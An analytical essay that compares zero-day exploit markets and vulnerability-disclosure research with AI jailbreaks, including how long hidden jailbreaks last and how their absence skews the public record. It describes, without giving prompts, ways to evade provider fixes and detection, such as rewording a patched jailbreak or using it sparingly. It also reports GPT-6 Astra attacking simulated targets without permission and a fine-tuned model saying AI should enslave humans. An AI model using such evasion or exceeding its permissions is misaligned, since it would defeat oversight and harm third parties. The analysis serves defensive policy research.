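Zero-day brokers publish price lists, buy exploits from researchers and resell them to a few clients. According to the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog, they don't notify the software company, so that the exploit stays usable for the buyer. TrendAI's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter* compares public price lists from early 2026, including that of Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates with institutional clients. In 2023 the Russian broker Operation Zero raised its top offer for phone exploits from $200,000 to $20 million. SecurityWeek reported that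 the firm claims to work with private and government organisations in Russia and described the end user as a country outside NATO.

Criminals also advertise exploits to one another. Positive Technologies' *Sale of a 0‑day exploit for iOS* (2026) records a dark-web listing from April for an exploit that supposedly gives full access to an iPhone's photos, messages and stored passwords.

| Buyer or seller | Exploit | Price | Recorded by |
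|---|---|---|---|
| Operation Zero, broker | Complete takeover of an iPhone or Android phone | Up to $20 million | SecurityWeek |
| Crowdfense, broker | iPhone takeover that needs no click from the owner | $5–7 million | TrendAI |
| Crowdfense, broker | Android takeover that needs no click | $5 million | TrendAI |
| Crowdfense, broker | Attack through the Chrome browser that needs one click | $2–3 million | TrendAI |
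| Google, bounty | Android attack combining five flaws | $605,000, a record in 2022 | ForkLog |
| Anonymous criminal seller | Claimed iPhone takeover | $17,000 for exclusive rights, $900–3,000 otherwise | Positive Technologies |

A single sale at Operation Zero's top price would exceed the roughly $17 million that Google paid in bounties in all of 2025. Prices have also risen steeply. *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2012) cited industry estimates of up to $250,000 for a new vulnerability, and Crowdfense's lowest iPhone offer is 20 times that.

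The criminal seller asked for about 1/300 of what Crowdfense offers for an iPhone takeover. Someone who had such an exploit could probably earn far more from a broker, so the listing is likely to be a fraud or an exaggeration. Its ordinary and exclusive prices still show what a buyer might pay for secrecy. The seller would need between six and 19 ordinary sales to match one exclusive sale, and each extra buyer makes the flaw more likely to become known.

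Spyware companies use exploits in products that they sell to governments, much as a jailbreak-as-a-service seller provides a model's answers but not the prompt. A government therefore no longer needs its own specialists to attack someone with a zero-day. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) attributed more of the zero-days used in 2025 to spyware companies and their customers than to traditional state espionage groups, a first in Google's records.

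### How governments decide what to disclose

A government that holds a zero-day has to decide whether to tell the software company. If it does, the company can protect everyone who uses the program, including the government's own citizens, but the government loses a way into its targets' computers. In the United States, several agencies decide together through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. They weigh the flaw's value for intelligence or police work against the damage others could do with it. The chance of rediscovery matters a lot, because keeping a flaw secret puts fewer people at risk if nobody else is likely to find it.

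*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation study, sets out the arguments for and against governments keeping software flaws secret. If a program contains many similar flaws, there is less reason to disclose one, because an attacker can find another and disclosure protects people only modestly. There is also less reason to disclose if flaws are very hard to find, because an adversary probably won't find the one the government holds. But even a small chance of discovery may be too much when the flaw could expose millions of people.

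Outsiders can't check how well the agencies make this choice, because the US government reveals little about what it holds. Dave Aitel and Matt Tait, quoted in Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, called the process "ill-equipped" to resolve such technical and operational questions. The article also points out that if rediscovery is rare and flaws last long enough, officials acting in good faith would rarely vote to disclose any that the National Security Agency (NSA) holds.

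Undisclosed vulnerabilities can also leak through theft. A group called the Shadow Brokers released hacking tools taken from the NSA, and the WannaCry worm relied on one of the vulnerabilities those tools exploited. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) argues that officials should account for the risk of theft as well as rediscovery.

Exploits are expensive to maintain because they stop working and need replacing. In a separate study, RAND researchers estimated that a US cyber weapons programme would need $125 million to $375 million over five years to maintain at least five working weapons. That is $5 million to $15 million per weapon per year if the programme maintains exactly five.

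AI has put the disclosure system under pressure by making vulnerabilities easier to find. Daniel (2026) argues in *After the Flood* that the US needs to change how it decides which ones to keep secret. The US government has started a coordination programme called Gold Eagle. Geller (2026) reports in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that experts called its promises overblown but said it could help organisations decide what to fix first.

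### How long attackers use a zero-day before anyone notices

Bilge and Dumitras, who worked at the security company Symantec, looked for attacks that exploited flaws before the public knew about them. Symantec had records of program files that 11 million real computers had downloaded since February 2008, including files that nobody had recognised as malicious at the time. The researchers took vulnerabilities that had since become public, identified malicious files that exploited them, and searched the records for each file's first appearance. If a computer had downloaded the file before the vulnerability became public, the attacker had used a zero-day.

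They found 18 such vulnerabilities, 11 of which were not previously known to have been zero-days. Attackers had used the 18 for between 19 days and 30 months before disclosure, with an average of 312 days. The attackers used most of them sparingly, since 15 of the 18 reached fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers.

The true average is probably longer. Some attacks may have started before the records did, and the researchers could not tell how long an attacker had held an exploit before first using it. Their method also only worked for flaws that later became public, so it could not find zero-days that were still secret in 2012. It missed 24 zero-days that Symantec's analysts had reported, many because the malicious file changed from copy to copy.

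Google publishes an annual count of zero-days that attackers have exploited, based on its own research and other reliable reports. Charrier and colleagues recorded 90 in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and a record 100 in 2023. They linked nine of the 2025 cases to groups that were probably or certainly after money, up from five the year before. One group was exploiting Oracle business software by 9 August, weeks before a patch was available, and later sent extortion emails to executives at many organisations.

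These figures include only attacks that someone detected and disclosed. Browsers accounted for less than a tenth of the 2025 total, well below their share in 2021 and 2022. Charrier and colleagues think better browser security explains part of the decline, but they also think attackers have become better at hiding. Similarly, a month with few reported jailbreaks could mean that models have become harder to jailbreak or that attackers are better at hiding their jailbreaks.

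### How long a private stock lasts

Ablon and Bogart had rarer evidence, information about 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016 that their owners had kept secret. It came from a private research group, which they called BUSBY to protect its identity. More than half of the underlying vulnerabilities were still unknown to the public in March 2016.

The researchers checked whether and when each vulnerability had become public. Because many had not, they used survival analysis, a statistical method that can estimate an average lifetime even when some lifetimes have not ended. From the 127 exploits with good enough dates, they estimated an average life after discovery of 6.9 years, with an uncertainty range of about 5.4 to 8.8 years. A quarter of exploits lasted less than about 18 months, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years.

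Exploits that the group had bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average. The sellers may also have offered them to other customers, or held them for some time before selling them. If the same is true of jailbreaks, those that are sold will not last as long as those their finders keep, and a study of the market would underestimate how long finders can use the ones they keep.

The team also measured how often outsiders found and disclosed the same vulnerabilities. Outsiders disclosed 5.76% of the stock in a typical year and 0.87% in a typical 90-day period, but 40% over all 14 years. The 14-year figure is much higher because it includes every vulnerability made public since the beginning, while the annual figure counts only those disclosed since the last check.

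Vulnerabilities could also be lost without being rediscovered, when software companies rewrote their code and removed flaws that no one had recognised as security problems.

### How often two people report the same flaw

Herr and colleagues approached rediscovery from the other direction, using flaws that people had reported. They collected records of serious vulnerabilities in four open-source products and looked for cases where two independent parties had reported the same one. (For OpenSSL, which had few records, they also included vulnerabilities of medium severity.)

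| Software | Vulnerabilities | Found more than once | Rediscovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Chrome, browser | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Google Android, phone system | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Mozilla Firefox, browser | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL, encryption library | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

The researchers first published higher rates for Chrome and Firefox in July 2017 and corrected them that October. Google's database had labelled some reports as duplicates when the same person, or Google's automated testing system, had filed both. After the researchers checked the records by hand, both rates fell by about three percentage points.

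Even the corrected figures probably miss some rediscoveries. Once a company has published a fix, a second finder has little reason to report the flaw, so the researchers could count only duplicates reported before the fix. Poor record-keeping hides others. Two teams found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records credited only one.

### Why the estimates differ

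The rediscovery rates in the two 2017 studies differ most over short periods. Within three months, people had rediscovered 9.5% of the Chrome flaws and 20.2% of the Android ones, compared with 0.87% of the privately held flaws in RAND's study.

The main reason is that the studies compared different groups. Herr and colleagues counted cases in which two parties reported the same flaw to its maker. Such people often use the same testing tools and may search the same part of a program because a well-known researcher has just found something there. Ablon and Bogart compared a private group with the public. They suggest that people who develop exploits for private use look for different flaws and use different methods, such as studying code by hand instead of running automatic tests.

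The two studies also looked at different kinds of flaws. About 60% of the flaws RAND studied were in closed-source software, mostly Microsoft's, whereas Herr and colleagues used open-source products, whose code anyone can read. RAND's group had also turned every flaw into an exploit, while some of the flaws in the bug reports may be hard to use in an attack.

The choice of rediscovery rate can change a government's decision to disclose a flaw or keep it secret. If a government plans to keep a flaw secret for one year, and anyone who rediscovers it will use it to do harm, then at RAND's rate the government should disclose it when the harm would be more than about 17 times the benefit of secrecy. At the Android rate, the threshold is less than five times the benefit. Herr and colleagues warn against applying their rates directly to the NSA's stock, because nobody outside the agency knows what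 it contains. They deleted such a calculation from their revised paper.

RAND measured how often the public finds a vulnerability that a private holder already has, which is the more relevant measure for someone hiding a jailbreak. But its estimate is based on the work of highly skilled exploit developers. Herr and colleagues studied bug reporters, who search with shared tools and find the same bugs more often. Many criminals are more like these reporters because they adapt their jailbreaks from public ones.

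Rediscovery rates also vary with severity. The bounty company Bugcrowd told Herr and colleagues that more than one person had found 16.9% of its most severe flaws, compared with 28.1% of those one level below. If jailbreaks follow the same pattern, rediscovery will expose minor ones more often than dangerous ones.

### AI has probably made rediscovery more common

The 2017 rates come from a time when people did most of the searching. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* reports a test of seven publicly available AI models, which looked for a critical flaw in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages. The flaw was not in their training data. The best of the earlier models spent 25 hours and $350 without finding it. By July 2026, finding it cost $43, and by September it cost about $4 and took 13 minutes. Xint sells AI security testing and chose the flaw, so the exact costs may not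 apply elsewhere, but the improvement is too large to dismiss.

A hint that a flaw exists may now be enough to find it. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose AI agents found an exploit from only a rough idea of the flaw, before the public patch was available. A seller who advertises a zero-day has to describe it somehow, and that description may now help a reader find the flaw without paying.

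Markovic (2026) reports in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* that monthly vulnerability disclosures doubled in 2026, and that half of the vulnerabilities AI discovered let an attacker run code on someone else's machine. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. How this will affect the exploit trade is "one of the most hotly debated topics today", according to d'Antoine's *Introducing the Half-Day* (2026).

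Making vulnerabilities easier to find should shorten the time that existing zero-days stay secret, while helping people find new ones. The same may be true of jailbreaks, since OpenAI and other providers now search for them automatically.

### How jailbreaks differ

#### Finding and using a jailbreak

How hard a jailbreak is to find depends heavily on the model. Testers jailbroke Grok 4.5 for less than $300, whereas thousands of hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 by June 2026. A software flaw can also be easy to find, but an attacker then has to turn it into an exploit, which took RAND's group a median of 22 days. A jailbreak, by contrast, is ready to use as soon as the model gives a useful answer.

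Hoarding a jailbreak is pointless if anyone can break the model for $300, because the secret is worth little more than that. It becomes attractive for models whose jailbreaks take months to find, since others can't quickly buy the same advantage.

Jailbreaks are usually less reliable than good exploits. The iPhone listing promised 95% stability. The seller may have been lying, but buyers evidently expect an exploit to work nearly every time. With a jailbreak, a model can answer a request once and refuse the same request a minute later. For most of 2023, the average public jailbreak prompt failed about a third of the time on GPT-3.5. An answer can also be wrong, which the attacker may not discover until the malware fails.

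Even a jailbreak that usually works is likely to fail at some point in a long project. Suppose, for illustration, that a project needs 20 forbidden answers and each attempt has an independent 90% chance of success. The chance of getting all 20 answers, each on the first attempt, is only 12%. Allowing a second attempt at each request raises it to 82%, but each extra attempt gives the provider another suspicious request to notice.

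A jailbreak that works on several companies' models has an advantage over a software exploit, because its holder can switch to another model when one is fixed. A software exploit normally depends on particular code, and the iPhone listing named one version of Apple's system and a range of chips. A jailbreak may depend on something that many models learned in training. In 2023, some public prompts worked on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. More recent evidence suggests that transfer is patchy, since only two of the seven methods that a researcher found with Carnegie Mellon colleagues worked on Claude.

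#### What the provider can see

A software company usually doesn't see an attack on its product, because the attack takes place on the victim's computer. Charrier and colleagues note that most routers and similar devices can't run the security software that would detect an intruder, so the true number of zero-days against them is probably higher than the 14 they counted. But someone who jailbreaks a hosted model has to send the attack to the provider, which is how Google could confirm that Xanthorox used Gemini.

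A provider may receive a jailbreak request without recognising it, so a holder can make a jailbreak last longer by using it less. Suppose, hypothetically, that the provider notices one use in 500. Someone who uses the jailbreak ten times a day can expect to lose it after about 50 days, while someone who uses it once a week could keep it for more than nine years if nothing else changed. The zero-day attackers in Symantec's records seem to have made a similar choice when they limited most of their attacks to a few computers. The jailbreaks that last longest may therefore be the least useful to their owners.

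Visibility should also make jailbreaks less attractive to intelligence agencies. An agency that jailbreaks Claude has to send Anthropic the questions it wants answered, whereas it can use a phone exploit without telling Apple whom it is spying on.

#### What a fix changes

Software companies can publish a patch quickly, but their customers have to install it. RAND researchers estimating the cost of cyber weapons found that minor updates arrive every 20 days on average for mobile phones and every 178 days for industrial control systems. Criminals can therefore exploit a disclosed vulnerability before customers install the patch. Bilge and Dumitras found that attacks using a vulnerability increased by a factor of between two and 100,000 after it became public, as other criminals copied exploits that still worked on unpatched computers.

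A provider can fix a hosted model without any action by users, which probably helps explain why, by late 2024, jailbreaks on criminal forums were failing within days. Publishing a jailbreak after such a fix is much less dangerous than publishing a software exploit, at least if the method doesn't work on other models.

Central control lets a provider fix a jailbreak quickly, but the long-lived public prompts of 2023 showed that this doesn't always happen. A fix may also block only the wording the provider has seen. Typing errors got around much of OpenAI's November 2023 fix, whereas Anthropic's classifier for the technique in the Amazon report blocked it almost every time in the company's tests.

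Software fixes can be partial too. Herr and colleagues describe how the first patch for Stagefright, a group of flaws that let an attacker hijack an Android phone with a media message, left many related flaws open. But an engineer can usually find the faulty code and test whether the patch has corrected it, whereas nobody can list every wording that might exploit the same weakness in a model. When a private jailbreak stops working, its owner may therefore be able to revive it by keeping the underlying idea and changing a few sentences. Estimates of how long jailbreaks last depend heavily on whether the revised version counts as a new one.

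Open-weight models are closer to ordinary software, and in one respect worse, because their makers can release a safer version but can't recall or change the copies people already have. Ablon and Bogart call a software flaw "immortal" if the company no longer maintains the product, and a jailbreak for a downloaded model is immortal in the same way. But there is little reason to keep such a jailbreak secret when uncensored models are available.

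### How many jailbreaks could criminals be holding?

The size of a secret stock depends on how fast people add to it and how long each item lasts:

number held = new discoveries per month × average months held

If criminals find six serious jailbreaks a month and keep each for four months, they hold 24 at any time. If they find them at the same rate but keep each for seven years, or 84 months, they hold 504. The number they hold is the rate of discovery multiplied by how long they keep each one. This is Little's law, which applies to any stock with steady rates of addition and loss.

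The figures are only illustrative. Nobody knows whether criminals find six serious jailbreaks a month, or one, or 50. Four months is a guess at how long a private jailbreak might last against a provider that is looking for it. Seven years is RAND's average lifespan for software exploits, rounded up, and comes from a single group of specialists. Google's count of 90 zero-days a year can't replace the six discoveries a month, because it includes only zero-days caught in use, not all those found.

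The larger figure can't describe today's chatbots. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so by December 2026 nobody had held a ChatGPT jailbreak for much more than four years. At six discoveries a month, the stock would be only about 288 even if every jailbreak still worked. Most of the early ones would be useless by now, because providers retire old models, as OpenAI did with the models behind three early criminal chatbots.

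How long a jailbreak of a hosted model lasts may depend much more on the provider's own work than on the chance that an honest tester finds the same jailbreak. An average life of four months corresponds to losing a quarter of working jailbreaks each month. RAND's rediscovery rate for zero-days, 5.76% a year, is about half a percent a month. If jailbreaks were rediscovered at that rate, detection, fixes and model changes would have to account for nearly all the losses, and ending rediscovery completely would lengthen the average life by less than three days.

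An average lifetime can also hide the jailbreaks that matter most. Suppose that five of the six found each month last one month and the sixth lasts 19 months. The average is still four months and the working stock is still 24, but 19 of those 24 are long-lived, even though most new discoveries fail quickly. The lifetimes of the exploits RAND studied varied in much the same way.

AI could change both how quickly criminals discover jailbreaks and how long each one lasts. If it doubles the rate of discovery and halves the average life, criminals still hold 24 jailbreaks but replace them twice as often. If it speeds up discovery by attackers more than removal by providers, the number they hold grows.

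Choosing between these possibilities would require knowing when each private jailbreak first worked and when it stopped working. Ablon and Bogart could estimate how long software exploits lasted because a group that had kept them secret shared its records, but the available figures for jailbreaks describe methods that their holders had already disclosed.

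## How do undisclosed jailbreaks bias the public record?

Undisclosed jailbreaks make AI models look safer than they are, and the public record probably omits a larger share of serious flaws than of trivial ones. The record also contains errors that make models look more dangerous, such as false advertisements and reports of jailbreaks that no longer work. These errors don't make up for the missing flaws because they mostly add minor or untrue entries, so even a long record can lack the most important jailbreaks.

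### From a flaw to a public report

A flaw enters the public record only if it exists, someone finds it, someone recognises it as a flaw, and someone who knows about it discloses it. A model can therefore have a low count because it has few flaws, or because few of its flaws were found, recognised or disclosed. The four models in this table are invented, and each has five published jailbreaks.

| Model | Flaws that exist | Flaws found | Flaws recognised | Flaws disclosed |
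|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 100 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 100 | 50 | 5 | 5 |
| D | 100 | 50 | 50 | 5 |

Someone who reads only the published reports can't tell these models apart. Few people have tested Model B thoroughly. Model C's users keep getting forbidden answers without realising that the answers are forbidden, and most people who jailbreak Model D don't report it. More testing would reveal Model B's flaws, but it would add little to the public record on Model D if the new testers didn't report their jailbreaks either.

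Companies influence what people recognise as a flaw. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined how 264 AI companies handle vulnerability reports. Eleven policies mentioned jailbreaks, and only three of those accepted reports of them. Google excluded them partly on the grounds that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. By contrast, nine of the ten policies that mentioned model extraction, in which an attacker copies a company's model, accepted reports of it. A tally of accepted reports would therefore tend to show more model extraction than jailbreaking, however common each was.

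The count also depends on which jailbreaks people include. Anthropic said in June 2026 that no tester had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. But *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites Anthropic's documentation that AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. Both statements can be true if AISI's method unlocked only a limited range of requests. In that case, a count of known universal jailbreaks would have been zero, even though AISI had developed a narrower one.

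Disclosure can fail even when everyone is honest. Piao and colleagues found that 36% of the companies they studied had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Confidentiality terms cause similar gaps in the record of ordinary software flaws. Schneier's *Legal Restrictions on Vulnerability Disclosure* describes a talk about bounty programmes whose terms can prohibit researchers from ever sharing what they find.

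Academic researchers hold back details too. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025), a review of 54 papers on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks, found that half withheld their source code or prompts. Only 40% of peer-reviewed papers released this material, compared with 68% of preprints. Withholding a dangerous method can be responsible, but outsiders then find it harder to check whether the method works or has already appeared elsewhere.

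### What silence is worth

In a hypothetical set of 200 new models, half have a serious flaw, and there is a 90% chance that someone will find it in each flawed model. If finders disclose everything, 90 of the flawed models get a public report and ten don't. Assuming no false reports, the 100 sound models don't get one either. Ten of the 110 models without a report are therefore flawed, so a model without a report has about a 9% chance of a serious flaw, down from 50%.

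If only 30% of the findings become public, people still find the flaw in 90 models but disclose it in only 27. The other 73 flawed models have clean records, and they make up about 42% of the 173 models with clean records. A clean record is then almost worthless as evidence that a model lacks the flaw, even though people searched just as hard.

This is an application of Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in the light of new evidence. If q is the chance of a flaw before anyone looks, f is the chance that someone finds it and d is the chance that a finding becomes public, then:

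chance of a flaw after silence = q(1 − fd) / (1 − qfd)

| Chance that a finding becomes public | Chance of a serious flaw after silence |
|---|---|
| 100% | 9% |
| 80% | 22% |
| 30% | 42% |
| 10% | 48% |
| 0% | 50% |

The calculation assumes that finders always recognise the flaw, and that the public sees every disclosure and can tell a true report from a false one. It also treats the 30% as the chance that anyone discloses the flaw. If three people find it and each independently has a 30% chance of disclosing it, the chance that at least one does is about 66%, and if nobody does, the chance that there is a flaw falls to 29%. Extra finders lower that chance much less if they all belong to one criminal group or have signed the same confidentiality agreement.

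The result also depends on the starting figure of 50%, which may be too low. AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, so someone might reasonably start at 90% for a new model. If no one disclosed a flaw, the chance that one existed would then still be 87% at the 30% disclosure rate, and 47% even if finders disclosed everything.

### Are the serious flaws the missing ones?

A record can include most flaws and still understate the share that are severe. Suppose a model has 100 mild flaws and 20 severe ones, and finders disclose 80 of the mild flaws and 4 of the severe ones. Severe flaws then make up about 5% of the record (4 of 84) but about 17% of all the model's flaws (20 of 120).

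The overall disclosure rate in this example is 70%. Applying that rate to the four published severe flaws gives an estimate of about six severe flaws in total, but the true number is 20. Reporting the 20 undisclosed mild flaws would make the record more complete, but would reduce the share of severe flaws in it to less than 4%.

Nobody has measured whether people disclose valuable jailbreaks less often than trivial ones. That would require knowing how many of each exist, including hidden ones. The indirect evidence is strongest for jailbreaks that help with biological or chemical weapons, because the bounty programmes for these require confidentiality. By contrast, Anthropic lets people publish cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 after coordinating with the company, and anyone can post a trivial jailbreak, such as one that makes a chatbot swear. Honest finders therefore have less freedom to publish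 some of the most dangerous jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic's cyber channel is more open because of outside pressure from the US government's action against Fable 5, not because of the severity of the risk.

The evidence that criminals hide jailbreaks is mostly about their motive. A jailbreak that earns money is worth hiding. Mascellino described Trim, who relied on one for a commercial product, but this is a single case, and it became public.

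Serious jailbreaks also attract more attention than trivial ones, which should make people more likely to disclose them. Word of the Fable 5 jailbreak reached US officials within days of the model's release, and AISI's universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 made the news. The disclosure rate for trivial jailbreaks could be very low too, because most of them are too uninteresting to report. Someone who gets a chatbot to write a rude poem, for example, may never mention it.

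In these well-known cases, the public learned that a jailbreak existed but got little or no detail about how to repeat it. There is good evidence that people are less likely to publish the methods behind serious jailbreaks, but much weaker evidence that they are less likely to reveal that such jailbreaks exist.

Severity ratings can add to the bias. Anthropic's draft scale adds a discoverability score to the scores for what a jailbreak can do and how easily an attacker can use it. A method scores zero for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential or if finding it takes months of specialist work. The same jailbreak can therefore get a higher rating after someone publishes it. That makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond, but even a complete list of ratings could understate what the hidden methods can do. As the draft is worded, months of work would earn a zero even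 if a criminal had done the work. Anthropic can raise the final rating if it thinks the formula has underestimated the risk.

### Delays and gaps in coverage

Jailbreaks that people intend to publish are missing from the record until they are published. If every finder waits 90 days for a fix, a 60-day-old model will have an empty record however many people have broken it. The record is therefore least complete for new models, just when governments and customers are deciding whether to trust them. By the time the jailbreaks are published, the provider may have released a newer model. AISI tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and by early August OpenAI's flagship was GPT-5.6 Sol.

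A better attack method can also make an accurate record out of date. According to CNAS, Anthropic reported in January 2026 that testers had spent over 1,700 hours and made 198,000 attempts against its defences without finding a universal jailbreak. The next month, AISI developed a more powerful way to search for jailbreaks, and in April it broke GPT-5.5 in six hours. These tests involved different companies' systems, so they don't show that Anthropic's January defences would have failed. But the January result covers only the methods testers had at the time, and flaws they couldn't find may be easy to find with a newer method.

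The record covers some kinds of misuse much better than others. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, relies heavily on media reports and public submissions. Piao and colleagues analysed 320 of its incidents involving the companies in their study. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26%, and misinformation made up 15%. They warn that the database favours newsworthy events, and that technical flaws may be missing because a company fixed them quietly or never detected the attacker. Criminals who use jailbreaks to write malware try to avoid notice, so their misuse is probably less likely to be recorded than misinformation, which is designed to attract attention.

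Researchers can introduce a similar bias when they choose what to read. Hughes and colleagues selected some cybercrime forum threads at random and others with a language model instructed to find relevant discussions. The model's selection was overwhelmingly threads about writing software with AI, which were a fairly small part of the forum activity. The random sample included uses of AI that were more common but absent from the model's selection. The researchers concluded that this kind of search mostly finds what its user already knows to ask for, which would make it a poor way to look for an unfamiliar jailbreak.

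### Errors that make models look less safe

Criminal advertisements can add nonexistent threats to the public record. Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026) describes ordinary AI models that sellers pass off as hacking tools. Experts from the security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University examined the leaked source code of one such service, which had more than 4,000 registered users, of whom only about 200 had paid. The service used an open-weight Mistral model with instructions to act like an AI without restrictions, and it mostly retold published articles about cybersecurity. It couldn't scan computers for openings or write viruses that changed their own code, although the seller had advertised both. Someone who counted advertisements would have recorded a powerful criminal AI with thousands of users.

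Duplicates also inflate the count. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention research that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. These are real jailbreaks, but many may exploit the same few weaknesses. If 10 weaknesses each have 12 successful wordings, a researcher could report either 10 flaws or 120, and the larger number is a poor measure of how much work the provider has to do.

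Old jailbreaks also stay in the record after they stop working. Readers can check whether a published method still works only if the author identified the exact model version. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a review of research on language models and security, found that every paper it covered had at least one methodological problem, at least partly, and that more than a fifth did not clearly identify the model. The papers discussed only 16% of the problems that the reviewers thought were at least likely to be present.

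Some published jailbreaks were less effective than they seemed. Researchers may count a jailbreak as successful whenever the model stops refusing, even if its answer is wrong. Mei, Liu and colleagues argue in *“Not Aligned” is Not “Malicious”* that many recorded jailbreaks may be hallucinations, in which the model made up an answer that only looked dangerous. Researchers often have a second AI system judge the answers, which can make the problem worse. Yan, Sun and colleagues worry in *Confusion is the Final Barrier* that the two systems mislead each other, since the judge may mistake a convincing imitation of criminal advice for the real thing.

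Weapon recipes are hard to check safely, so in *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) used harmless questions with known answers, in subjects such as mathematics. They trained models to refuse these questions, then tried eight existing jailbreaks and checked whether the answers were right. The usefulness of the answers varied widely between jailbreaks. Two methods that get past refusals equally often can therefore pose very different risks, and a record that lists only success rates won't show the difference.

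Companies can benefit from exaggerating the threat. Hughes and colleagues describe heavy press coverage of criminal AI and marketing by security companies, but in their forum data the number of threads about WormGPT stayed below 25 even at its peaks. They also discuss how AI companies can gain from warning about how dangerous a technology could become. Such warnings also make the technology sound powerful, which can attract investors, and they can encourage regulation that only large firms can afford to follow.

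False reports weaken the evidence from a public report more than the evidence from silence. Suppose that any model, sound or flawed, has a 20% chance of attracting a false report that the public can't tell from a true one. At the 30% disclosure rate, a model with no reports still has a 42% chance of a serious flaw, because false reports are equally likely for sound and flawed models. But a report no longer proves that a flaw exists, and a model with at least one report has only about a 68% chance of having one.

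False entries can offset missing ones and produce the right total by accident. In the severity example, 84 of the 120 flaws were public. If the record also contained 36 false or duplicate reports, it would have 120 entries but still be missing 16 of the 20 severe flaws.

### What providers know and the public doesn't

A provider usually knows more than the public about its own model's jailbreaks. In 2025, Anthropic said it ran more powerful classifiers after the fact to identify jailbreaks, paid people to report them and hired outside companies to watch public forums and black markets. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has also arranged for its member companies to share information about jailbreaks. Outsiders don't know how much those companies share.

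When no findings are public, a provider and the public can therefore reach different conclusions about whether a serious flaw exists. Suppose that 30% of findings become public and that finders report another 50% only to the provider. If there are no public or private reports, the provider can lower its estimate of the chance of a serious flaw from 50% to 22%. The public, which can't see private reports, should lower its estimate only to 42%. If a private report does arrive, the provider knows about the flaw while the public's estimate is still 42%.

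A provider could close this gap by truthfully stating that it has received no serious reports, but it has a reason to play down the reports it receives. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that developers like to boast about how well their models resist attack and also judge the severity of reported jailbreaks themselves, often by unpublished rules. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that documents about a model's risks could help someone prove negligence in a lawsuit, which gives a company a reason to ignore reports and may discourage it from keeping records at all.

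Some reporting systems also provide very little information to the provider. Google relies on feedback tools inside its products, such as a thumbs-down button with a label for unsafe answers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools and found ways to complain about particular answers but none to describe a jailbreak method. Google could receive many complaints about the same jailbreak without learning how it works, unless someone examined the conversations.

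A government sometimes learns of a jailbreak before the provider does. Anthropic said that the US order against Fable 5 gave no specific details of the government's concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. For a short time, Anthropic had to guess at what the government knew, and the public knew only that the model had disappeared. The company then found a report that it believed was the basis for the order, but the two sides still disagreed about how serious the flaw was. CNAS noted that Anthropic called the jailbreak potential and narrow, while the administration stressed that the report came from a highly credible partner.

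### What jailbreaks can show about alignment

Even a complete record of jailbreaks would mainly document misuse. A jailbreak shows that safeguards against misuse can fail, but not that the model would pursue harmful aims without prompting, which is one form of misalignment.

Researchers test for misalignment differently. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, by CSIS, another Washington think tank, describes tests in which researchers give a model a goal and access to tools, then introduce conflicting instructions, a threat of shutdown or a chance to escape oversight. CSIS cautions that bad behaviour in these stress tests doesn't mean that today's models have malicious objectives.

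AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports a test of this kind. AISI gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a cybersecurity evaluation, with the model's cyber classifiers switched off and another AI system simulating the computers involved. The model sometimes attacked simulated targets it had no permission to attack, and did so more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. Nobody had to trick the model into this behaviour, so a list of jailbreaks would not include it.

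Training can also make a model behave badly without a jailbreak. yongzx's *“Emergent misalignment” vs “Jailbroken models”* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code without telling the user. When asked questions unrelated to code, the model then gave malicious advice and said that AI should enslave humans.

Some people argue that jailbreaks are still evidence about alignment. Developers want a model to learn a general rule, such as not helping anyone build a weapon. If rewording a request gets the model to help, it may have learned only to refuse requests that resemble its training examples. The same kind of training might then fail to teach honesty or obedience to human oversight, and those failures could be harder to notice. *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* makes a similar argument. Inner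 misalignment means that a model has learned aims other than those its training was meant to teach. Alignment by default is the view that capable models will pick up good values from ordinary training because the training data contains so many good examples.

The post acknowledges that the argument is weaker in the other direction. If companies eventually stopped all jailbreaks after years of trial and error, that would be only weak evidence that alignment was easy.

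One reply to the post is that jailbreaks show only that alignment is imperfect. The important questions are then how badly a model behaves, in what situations and for how long. Someone looking for a jailbreak may try thousands of inputs and keep the one that works, so a success is weak evidence of how the model behaves in normal use. The harmful aim also comes from the user. A model that helps a user make a bomb is doing what the user wants, even though its developer trained it to refuse.

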